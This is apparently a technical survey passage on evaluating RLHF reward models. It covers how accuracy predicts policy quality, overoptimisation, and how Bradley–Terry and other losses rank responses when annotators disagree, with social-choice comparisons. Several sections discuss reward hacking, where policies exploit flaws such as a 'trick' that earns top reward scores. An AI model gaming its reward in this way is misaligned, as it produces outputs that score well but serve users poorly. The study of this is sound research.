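Several groups have measured the accuracy of many reward models, used each to improve a language model, and compared the reward models' accuracy with the quality of the resulting language models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did this for best-of-N and PPO. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to judge the trained models. The table lists the correlation between accuracy and the final result in each study, using Pearson's correlation unless marked otherwise.

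| Study | Language model | Use of the rewards | Measure of accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Tulu 3 8B | Best-of-16, 113 reward models | Picking the correct answer out of four | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Best-of-N, 10 reward models | RewardBench pairs | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | PPO, 10 reward models | RewardBench pairs | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | DPO, 9 reward models | Pairs judged by human voters | up to 0.77 |
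| Shang and colleagues | Four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO, 13 reward models | UltraFeedback responses | below 0.4, sometimes negative (Spearman) |

The best-of-N results are the most consistent, as expected, because best-of-N uses only the order. *RewardBench 2* averages over seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. *RM-Bench* (2024), using Tulu 2 13B, also finds that reward models with higher benchmark scores give larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

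Wen and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. They then measured what share of the improvement under the true reward a policy kept when it was optimised for another reward model instead. Accuracy predicted this share better for best-of-N than for PPO, which ran without a KL penalty. Calibration error hardly predicted it, with Spearman correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. This supports Sun and colleagues' view that order matters more than calibrated probabilities. But all ten models used the same loss and differed mainly in label noise, so the experiment varied accuracy much more deliberately than scale.

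In *RewardBench 2*, a more accurate reward model improves PPO results only up to a point. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to a similar level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Only weaker reward models, and those mismatched with the policy, did clearly worse.

Frick and colleagues found their higher correlation with a training method that uses only the order of the rewards. Each reward model ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired its top-ranked response, as the preferred one, with a response at a random rank, as the rejected one, and trained a model on these pairs with DPO. They then collected 12,190 votes on the trained models in Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on human-labelled pairs predicted the votes best, but scores on the older RewardBench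 correlated negatively with them. The choice of test pairs can therefore matter as much as accuracy itself. Both correlations are imprecise, because the study had nine reward models and the final ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each uncertain by about 10 points.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* and claim that moderately accurate reward models work best. They trained T5 models of three sizes with PPO to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, with accuracies from 44% to 77% depending on the task and the length of training. On each task, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy.

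This is weak evidence of a paradox. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by training the reward models for longer or shorter, which also changes the gaps between rewards. They looked for the best result among many reward models, and chance alone would usually place it below the top of the accuracy range. They also judged the results using other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate.

The problem persists in reward models that write out their judgements. *R-Align* (2026) compares two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which have similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

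### Errors among the highest scores

Average accuracy can mislead even for best-of-N, because choosing the highest reward also favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. It then orders 75% of pairs correctly. In best-of-16, the chosen response has an average learned reward of 2.50, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. Choosing by the true reward would give an average true reward of 1.77.

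Wen and colleagues use this model of errors to relate accuracy to the share of the learned reward that is real. They solve it numerically, but it has a simple form. If a is the accuracy, the share is

sin²(π · (a − ½)).

Here π is the number 3.14. The real share is 21% when accuracy is 65%, 50% when accuracy is 75%, and 90% when accuracy is 90%. Under these assumptions, a larger N always gives a better response on average, and accuracy determines how much better.

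Errors concentrated in a few responses can do much more harm. Suppose a reward model orders all responses correctly, except that the worst 1% contain a trick that earns them the highest score. Only pairs with exactly one such response are in the wrong order, so accuracy is about 98%. Yet best-of-N selects a response with the trick whenever the sample contains one, which happens 15% of the time with 16 candidates, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. At N = 500, selecting with the reward model that has 75% accuracy and normal errors gives a response 2.15 standard deviations above average, while selecting with the 98% accurate one almost always gives one of the worst responses.

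Frick and colleagues saw signs of this with real reward models. They tracked how often the answer a reward model selected was correct as the number of candidates rose to 32. On one set of programming problems, many reward models selected worse answers once there were enough candidates.

### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the true reward and optimised against others trained to imitate it. As optimisation continued, the learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. This fall is known as overoptimisation.

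Later work shows that accuracy alone doesn't predict when the true reward will fall. Wen and colleagues saw almost no fall as they increased N with one choice of true reward, but with another, the true reward fell for nearly all the reward models, even though some were about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal errors can't explain such a fall, because they only reduce the gain from each increase in N. The errors must get worse among the highest-scored responses, as in the example of the trick.

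Reinforcement learning can have the same problem without drawing hundreds of candidates, because each update makes high-scoring responses more common. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on learned rewards stopped gaining true reward sooner than policies trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes their true reward fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward while diverging less from the starting model. Variance therefore mainly affects how quickly a policy improves at first, and accuracy affects how far it can improve before the reward model's errors prevent further gains. A developer who stops after a few passes may reasonably choose a different reward model from one who trains for longer.

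### What a better test of order would measure

An accuracy test of a reward model for reinforcement learning should use the prompts and responses that occur in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found less benefit from matching the responses. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the result of PPO, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for accuracy on responses from three other models. For best-of-N, using the policy's own responses gave no better correlation than using the other models' responses.

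The quality of the test responses also affects how well accuracy predicts the trained model's results. PPO results depended most on whether a reward model could tell top-ranked responses from middling ones. For best-of-N, Wen and colleagues got better predictions from pairs of middling and poor responses, perhaps because best-of-N optimises less aggressively. They trained their reward models on data with randomly flipped labels, which are unlikely to create a specific flaw that appears only among the highest scores. To find such flaws, a developer could increase N and check the true quality of the selected responses at each value of N, as Frick and colleagues did.

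An average score can also hide weak categories of prompt. Frick and colleagues' predictions improved, to a correlation of 0.80, when they scored each reward model by its weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

Shang and colleagues measured harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrong order if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward, since training will probably make those responses less common anyway. It usually predicted the results of RLOO better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

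Some useful tests measure more than order. *RewardBench 2* includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A developer can also measure reward variance on the policy's responses before training, which takes little compute. Both accuracy and variance need rechecking during training, because the policy starts to produce responses that were too rare to appear in the original test.

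## Which order does each loss converge to when annotators disagree?

Measuring a reward model's accuracy assumes that the responses have a right order. But two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. If all the disagreements are mistakes, maximising agreement and minimising the Bradley–Terry loss normally lead to the same order, given enough data. If people want different things, the two objectives can rank different responses first.

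### Noise and disagreement

Annotator noise is random error around a shared order, while annotator disagreement is a systematic difference between people, or between the criteria they apply, that no single order fits. Pooled labels don't separate the two. If 60% of labels favour response A over response B, every annotator may be choosing A at random 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators may always choose A and the rest always B. A developer can tell these cases apart by asking the same people twice. Two labels from the same person agree 52% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second, whereas two labels from different people agree 52% of the time in both.

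*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats noise and disagreement as hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or a passing error of judgement. If u(A, z) is the value of A in context z, the share of labels that favour A over B is the probability that u(A, z) > u(B, z) for a random z, with ties counting as half.

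Disagreement doesn't always change the order. Each person's value for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that if the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, Bradley–Terry orders responses by their average value, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Sun and colleagues rely on an assumption of this kind when they derive the Bradley–Terry model from annotators with fixed personal biases. The order can change when some responses divide people more than others.

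Strong stochastic transitivity is a broad condition under which the response that most annotators prefer in a pair also does at least as well as the other one against every remaining response. The preferred response therefore has the higher average win rate, so majority preference and average win rate produce the same order. This order also has the fewest disagreements with annotators, because it follows the majority on every pair.

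Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more accurate when the reward gap is larger. This implies the condition, because the gap between the best and worst of three responses is the largest of the three gaps. The choice between agreement and average win rate therefore matters only when their assumption fails.

### Three responses and two groups

Suppose a user asks a contested question and the language model can give three answers. A takes a firm position, B sets out both sides, and C is vague. Sixty per cent of annotators want a firm answer and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% object to A's position and rank them B, C, A. Each annotator is consistent, so there is no noise.

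In this population, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because A beats B but does worse than B against C. If annotators judge all three pairs equally often, the possible orders contradict the following shares of their judgements:

| Order | A against B | A against C | B against C | Average contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 40% | 0% | 26.7% |
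| B, A, C | 60% | 40% | 0% | 33.3% |
| B, C, A | 60% | 60% | 0% | 40.0% |

The other three orders put C above B and contradict more judgements. Maximising annotation agreement therefore gives the order A, B, C, which agrees with 73.3% of judgements.

The next table shows the rewards each loss converges to when each response can have any reward. C's reward is set to zero, and the squared and hinge losses have a margin of 1. The classifier predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison.

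| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Classifier's logit | 1.79 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most annotators prefer A to B and A to C, but four of the five losses rank B first. The hinge loss ties A and B. The literal order-consistency objective selects A for best-of-N, while Bradley–Terry and classification, the two objectives that Sun and colleagues offer as ways to achieve order consistency, select B. These results assume unlimited labels, so more data won't remove the difference.

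On held-out labels, the Bradley–Terry model would have an accuracy of 66.7%, while a model that put A first would reach 73.3%. A developer could take the lower accuracy as a sign of poor training, even though the Bradley–Terry model had exactly minimized its loss.

Reinforcement learning can turn the small gap between A and B into a large difference in behaviour. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, the best policy at β = 1 returns B 51% of the time and A 38% of the time. At β = 0.1 it returns B about 95% of the time.

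### Why Bradley–Terry follows the average win rate

Let p_ij be the share of annotators who prefer response i to response j. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the expected Bradley–Terry loss is proportional to

−Σ p_ij · log σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. Raising r_i slightly changes this sum at the rate

Σ_j [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij].

The rate must be zero for every response at the minimum, so

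Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j p_ij.

The right side is the response's total wins, where being preferred 60% of the time counts as 0.6 of a win. The left side is the total that the fitted rewards predict. In the example, B has 0.4 wins against A and 1 against C, for a total of 1.4. The fitted rewards predict 0.58 and 0.82, which also add up to 1.4, because the first prediction is 0.18 too high and the second is 0.18 too low.

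To see that the rewards have the same order as the win totals, add a comparison of each response with itself, which counts as half a win. This adds one half to both sides of the equation. The left side becomes f(r_i), where

f(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r_j)

and the sum now covers all the responses, including i. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward, and two responses with equal wins must have equal rewards.

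The total wins of A, B and C are 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so their average win rates are 60%, 70% and 20%. B comes first because every annotator prefers it to C, while A wins both of its comparisons only narrowly. The fit has a finite solution despite the unanimous labels because some annotators prefer C to A and some prefer A to B, which limits how far B's score can rise above C's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for any form of hidden context in their Theorem 3.1. They note that Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) had explored similar links between preference learning and average win rates in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation for total wins back to Zermelo. He and several later authors assumed that the preferences really followed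 a Bradley–Terry model, an assumption the derivation above doesn't need.

A penalty on squared rewards doesn't change the order either. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a term proportional to r_i to the predicted win rate. The sum is still the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a stronger penalty pulls the rewards closer together but keeps them in order of average win rate.

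The direct comparison between two responses has less effect on their fitted order as the number of alternatives grows. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, and annotators also compare both with 100 other responses. The direct comparison gives A a lead of 0.8 wins. B overtakes A if its average win rate against the other 100 is more than 0.8 percentage points higher than A's. A language model can produce far more than 100 responses to most prompts, so with broad sampling, the fitted order of two responses depends almost entirely on how they compare with the alternatives.

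Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. An alternative numbered a was worth a to everyone if a was below 0.8. At or above 0.8, it was worth 2a in half of the cases and nothing in the other half, so its average value was still a. The learned rewards closely followed the average win rate, which falls sharply at 0.8. An alternative at 0.9 has the same average win rate as one at 0.4, although its average value is more than twice as high.

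### Which other losses follow the win rate?

The logistic and squared losses share a property that makes only the total wins matter. For both of them, the difference between the loss at a gap of z and the loss at a gap of −z is a straight line:

loss(z) − loss(−z) = −k · z.

The constant k is 1 for the logistic loss and 4m for the squared loss with margin m. Because of this property, the expected loss over all pairs splits into two parts:

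S(r) − k · Σ_i r_i · (W_i − (n − 1)/2).

Here n is the number of responses, W_i is response i's total wins, and S(r) depends on the rewards but not on the labels. The labels enter only through the win totals, so the fit does not depend on which opponents each response beat.

At the minimum, a response with more total wins can't have a lower reward than one with fewer. If it did, swapping the two rewards would reduce the loss, since S(r) is symmetric in the responses and would stay the same. With the squared loss, the rewards are also a linear function of the win totals. In the example, win totals of 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 give rewards of 0.53, 0.67 and 0 after C's reward is shifted to zero.

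The exponential loss and the likelihood for Thurstone's Gaussian errors lack this property. They often give the win-rate order anyway, as the exponential loss does in the example, but they aren't guaranteed to. Suppose 79% of annotators prefer B to C instead of all of them, and the other two pairs are unchanged. A now has 1.20 wins and B has 1.19, so Bradley–Terry puts A first, but the exponential loss still puts B slightly ahead.

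The hinge loss has the property only while the reward gaps stay between −m and m. Within this range, the example's labels push B's reward up twice as hard as A's. Once B is one margin above C, the unanimous preference for B over C has no further effect, and raising B more would only increase the loss from the comparison with A. A's reward also stops one margin above C's, because raising it further would increase the loss on annotators who prefer C to A by more than it reduced the loss on those who prefer A to B.

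The hinge loss with a fixed margin regularly produces ties like this. When each response has its own free reward, at least one optimal solution has reward gaps that are all whole multiples of the margin. Many responses can then share the same reward, and best-of-N has to choose among them arbitrarily.

The classifier's logit for each response depends only on the share of its comparisons that it wins. The classifier therefore gives the same order as Bradley–Terry when annotators compare every pair equally often, but the two orders can differ when annotators compare some pairs more often than others.

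### Cycles and majority votes

The majority preferences in the example can be combined into a single order. This isn't always possible, even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 40% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so any order contradicts at least one majority.

Suppose annotators judge each pair equally often, and 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Maximising agreement gives the order A, B, C, which goes against only the smallest majority, C over A, and contradicts 40% of judgements. Bradley–Terry gives B, A, C because it ranks the items by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.10 for B, 1.05 for A and 0.85 for C. That order contradicts 50% of judgements, the same as a random order would on average.

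No convex pairwise loss recovers the fewest-disagreements order in general, because finding that order is NP-hard, while efficient algorithms can minimise convex losses. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) also reports serious theoretical problems with many common losses for pairwise comparisons.

A developer can bring Bradley–Terry closer to majority preference by changing the labels instead of the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the three-response example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the order becomes A, B, C. Labels for the same pair no longer conflict after this step,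 so the fit needs a penalty on the rewards to have a finite solution.

Discarding contested pairs has a different effect. Before training their HelpSteer2 models, Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. In the example, a strict filter of this kind would remove both comparisons involving A and leave only the unanimous preference for B over C. A's rank would then depend entirely on what the network learned from other prompts.

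Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest separating the prediction of preferences from their aggregation. A model that predicts the share of annotators who prefer one response to another keeps the pairwise information that win totals discard. The developer can then compute an average win rate or a majority result from the same predictions. Some voting rules need more information than pairwise shares provide. Counting first choices, for example, generally requires knowing how individual annotators rank more than two responses.

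### The order depends on which pairs annotators compare

The win-rate theorem requires a balanced set of comparisons. If annotators never compare B with C in the example, Bradley–Terry gives A a reward of 0.41 and both B and C a reward of zero. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. B and C tie because they have identical records against A, so the fitted rewards don't reflect the one preference everyone shares.

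The next table shows which response comes first when annotators compare B with C at different frequencies and the other two pairs equally often.

| B–C comparisons relative to each other pair | Bradley–Terry | Classifier | Hinge, m = 1 | Maximum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A | A |
| One quarter as many | A | A | A and B tie | A |
| Two fifths as many | B | A | A and B tie | A |
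| Equally many | B | B | A and B tie | A |

Bradley–Terry switches from ranking A first to ranking B first when the B–C pair is one third as common as each of the other pairs. The squared loss switches at the same point, and the classifier switches at one half. Between one third and one half, Sun and colleagues' two proposed objectives disagree with each other, and one of them also disagrees with maximum agreement. At two fifths, for example, Bradley–Terry ranks B first, while the classifier and maximum agreement rank A first.

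Maximum agreement always puts A first in this example because A wins a majority against both alternatives. More generally, if the majority preferences contain no cycle, the order that maximises agreement doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every pair does appear. If there is a cycle, the frequencies can change which majority the order overrules.

The responses in training data are usually sampled, and some are more likely than others. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case. If both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, Bradley–Terry orders responses by their average win rate against that distribution, so win rates against common responses count more than win rates against rare ones.

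In the example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. Suppose a language model gives C 30% of the time at the start and 10% of the time after some training. A reward model trained on new comparisons from the same annotators would then rank A first, while the original ranked B first. The reward model's order therefore describes how the population compares each response with a particular language model's responses.

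In the earlier cross-prompt experiments, each response's average win rate also includes comparisons with responses to other prompts. If people who disagree about A also judge these comparisons differently, adding them can change the order of A and B, even when the model can assign any reward to each response. Sun and colleagues' simulations couldn't show this effect because their annotators all made random errors around the same true reward.

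### Near-duplicate responses

Adding copies of a response also changes its weight as an opponent. Suppose the language model writes one A, one C, and four versions of B that differ only in wording. Annotators treat the four versions as interchangeable and compare all six responses equally often.

| Responses in the data | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
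|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each of A, B and C | 56.7% | 63.3% | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| One A, four versions of B, one C | 58.3% | 56.7% | 2.50 | 2.43 | 0 |

These win rates count a response's comparison with itself as half a win. Adding copies of B puts A first because A now has four narrow wins over versions of B, while each version of B still has only one easy win, over C. The versions of B also split their comparisons with one another evenly, which brings their average closer to one half. Adding the copies roughly doubles the gap between A and C, from 1.24 to 2.50, although annotators' choices between those two responses are unchanged.

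Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate barely changes the existing rewards and the duplicate gets nearly the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard regularised Bradley–Terry fit lacks this property. Removing exact copies from the dataset isn't enough, because it leaves in near-duplicates such as paraphrases or versions with one adjective changed.

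Near-duplicates are common because language models often phrase the same answer in several ways. A popular answer can therefore take up much of the dataset even if each string appears only once. Whether such an answer gains or loses depends on which answers it is compared with. In the example, repeating B helps A because most annotators prefer A to B.

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how different it is from the others. They represent responses as points in a space and assign every location to the nearest response in the dataset. A response's weight is the share of the space assigned to it, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

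If the regions around A, B and C each cover a third of the space, the four versions of B share one third. The weighted fit then returns the original rewards of 1.24, 1.55 and 0. Another paraphrase of B would divide B's third more finely without increasing B's total weight.

The guarantee assumes that a small move in the space changes annotators' preferences only slightly. A one-character bug fix can violate this assumption, because two programs can be close in an embedding but very different in quality. The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance and defines the space of possible responses. If the region around C covered only a tenth of the space, the weighted fit would put A first. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers using the method must decide which responses count as close instead of finding duplicates.

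Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on answers that language models generated for one prompt, with language models as annotators. They made a second dataset with additional clones and trained neural networks on both. The clones changed the standard model's rewards significantly more than the weighted model's. The effect therefore also appeared when a network had to learn the rewards, but one prompt isn't enough to tell how large it is in ordinary preference data.

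### When the network cannot set each reward freely

The theorem also assumes that the model can set each response's reward independently. A neural network uses the same weights for every response, so changing one reward usually changes others. As a result, training can put two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on their order.

Suppose a reward model can score responses only by length. Annotators prefer the longer answer in most pairs, but they all prefer a concise proof to a slightly longer one with an error. The model learns to reward length, so it ranks the incorrect proof above the concise one. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit with balanced comparisons would always rank the concise proof higher, because a response that everyone prefers to another wins their direct comparison and does at least as well against every other opponent.

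According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, fitting them with any of a broad class of convex losses can reverse a unanimous preference for some sets of responses and annotators. The class includes the logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses, so switching between them doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer types of reward function.

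The learned order can be wrong because all the pairs share the same weights. A pair whose features barely differ produces a small reward gap, so it has little influence on the fit. Many other pairs, or a few with large feature differences, can then determine the direction of the weights and reverse the first pair's order. Xie and colleagues' NormBT addressed a related problem during training, where pairs with similar representations had weak gradients. The theorem shows that the wrong order can remain even after training reaches the exact minimum.

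A more flexible network reduces this problem, but it still learns an average win rate if the inputs don't reveal the source of the disagreement. In the three-response example, the text doesn't show which of the two groups is judging, so a single score can't give both groups the order they want, however large the network is.

### How much do annotators disagree?

Two annotators comparing the same responses often agree on which is better only about two thirds of the time. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found about 65% agreement, and Whitfill and Slocum measured 67% in 2025. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

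Siththaranjan and colleagues compared human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with new labels from GPT-3.5. The labels matched 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. That is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators, although agreement between people and a language model doesn't directly measure how often people disagree with each other.

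Very different populations can have the same average agreement rate. If a share p of annotators prefer one response, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 65% could mean that every pair splits people about 77 to 23, or that annotators are unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. On fresh labels, a model's ranking accuracy could be at most about 77% in the first case and 65% in the second.

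In the three-response example, two annotators agree 52% of the time about A and B, 52% about A and C, and always about B and C. The average is 68%, close to the measured rates. A population with one shared order and random errors can also produce 68%, so the published rates are consistent with the reversal in the example but don't show how often it happens. To estimate that, a developer would need to know which responses people disagree about and whether individual annotators repeat their choices.

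Annotators sometimes disagree because the prompt leaves out relevant information. For example, Pitis and colleagues note that the better response to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They built more than 20,000 examples in which changing the stated context reverses the preferred response. Existing models predicted preferences better when given relevant context, but they didn't always take it fully into account. Adding such context to the input lets the reward model predict part of the disagreement.

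A dataset can also mix labels based on different criteria. In Anthropic's data, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts often reveal which criterion was used, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled half of the data by the opposite criterion so that a reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the prompt.

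They then trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's value, and estimated the share of the variation in value that the prompt and response explain. It was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the combined data. A second version of the model, which predicts probabilities for ten possible values, gave 63%, 53% and 41%. The figures depend heavily on the model, but in both versions the share was lowest when the data mixed the two criteria. Ordinary labelling error alone can't explain the drop, because each half of the data had a higher share on its own.

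## Is the learned order the one a divided population would want?

Choices between two responses record what people prefer but not how much they care. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer response A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If everyone always chooses the response they value more, 60% of the labels favour A, and any loss that depends only on this split ranks A above B. The same split could come from a population in which the majority has the strong preference.

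The more consistently annotators choose the option they prefer, the less their pooled labels reveal about how much each group cares. If each person instead followed the Bradley–Terry model with these values as rewards, the 60% would choose A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while the 40% would almost always choose B, so 56% of all labels would favour B.

### Average win rate and average utility

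With balanced comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this with expected utility, the average value of a response across annotators or other hidden contexts. Both are averages over people:

expected utility of A = E_z[ u(A, z) ], average win rate of A = E_z[ F_z(u(A, z)) ].

Here u(A, z) is the value of A to person z, and F_z turns it into the share of alternatives that the person likes less. Someone who narrowly prefers A to every alternative therefore adds as much to A's win rate as someone who strongly prefers it. If a person's values for the alternatives are roughly normally distributed, F_z is S-shaped, so the win rate gives little weight to differences among very good responses or among very bad ones.

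Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American grants for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly and harms low-income students a great deal.

Ranking by win rate can also differ from ranking by expected utility when the majority is right about every pair. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank the three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Bradley–Terry puts B first. The table gives two sets of values that fit these rankings.

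| Values to the 60% (A, B, C) | Values to the 40% (A, B, C) | Average values (A, B, C) | Best on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6, 1.4, 0.4 | A |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 0.6, 4.54, 0.4 | B |

Both rows produce the same labels, so no training method could choose correctly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context can't in general identify the order of expected utilities, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this impossibility result to noisy annotators whose choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward gap. Noise sometimes reveals the better response, as in the opening example, but with anonymous labels this isn't guaranteed.

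### An incentive to misreport

Because the average win rate depends on every alternative, annotators can help their favourite by lying about a pair that doesn't include it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a known weakness of the Borda count, the voting rule that Bradley–Terry follows.

In the three-response example, B has 1.4 wins and A has 1.2. A's supporters already choose A every time, so they can't raise its total, but they can lower B's by claiming to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them do this, B's total falls below 1.2 and A comes first.

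Other voting rules have similar problems. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any rule that doesn't use chance either always picks the same voter's favorite or sometimes lets a voter gain by voting falsely. Paid annotators who judge a few random pairs have little reason to lie, but users who want to change how a product treats a contested topic have more.

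### Competing standards

Sun and colleagues assume a single true reward, so their argument doesn't determine which order a reward model should learn when people want different things. There are at least four candidates.

Shirali and colleagues favour average utility. They argue that comparisons never reveal a person's baseline, so a sensible rule must give the same order whatever constant we add to one person's rewards. Suppose response X is worth 3 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and Y is worth 1 to each. A rule that maximises the lowest individual reward ranks Y first. If we add 5 to both of Ben's rewards, his choices stay the same, but the rule now ranks X first. Averaging keeps the order the same, and Shirali and colleagues prove that under mild conditions only weighted sums of individual rewards do.

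But averaging people's utilities also requires a common unit. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, each person's utility is measured relative to the size of their own errors, so someone who chooses twice as consistently gets twice the weight. Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing the rule is ultimately a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

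Supporters of majority preference want the order to follow the larger group on each pair, which gives everyone an equal vote but ignores how strongly they prefer one answer. Defenders of the average win rate can argue that it favours broadly acceptable answers. Those who want to protect minorities object to any single order that sacrifices a small group's interests, and may prefer a separate reward function for each group.

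Shirali and colleagues' example of summary length shows how these standards differ. Three equally large groups value summaries as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With Bradley–Terry annotators, medium summaries have the highest win rate although they have the lowest average value. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but others might call it a fair compromise. The effect on behaviour is small, because medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative. If the reference model gave the three lengths equal probability, a KL-regularised policy at β = 1 would keep them almost equal, while a policy trained on average utility would produce medium summaries 26% of the time.

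### Axioms that the ordinary losses violate

Another approach is to set minimum requirements, or axioms, that any reasonable order should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some order agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that order, the model learns it.

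"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proves that common convex losses can reverse a unanimous preference when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. The proof shows that these losses can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even if each annotator's own ranking comes from such a reward and the developer sees every complete ranking.

The proof starts with three responses that two groups rank in opposite orders, and these rankings determine the best weights. It then adds a near-copy of each response, with one copy chosen so that everyone narrowly prefers it to its original. The copies hardly change the best weights, and these weights rank that original above its copy even though everyone prefers the copy.

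Training on majority labels satisfies the majority axiom but can still violate Pareto optimality. Choosing the order with the fewest disagreements among those a linear reward can produce can also violate it. Maximising annotation agreement, the literal order-consistency objective, therefore has the same weakness when the reward model is linear.

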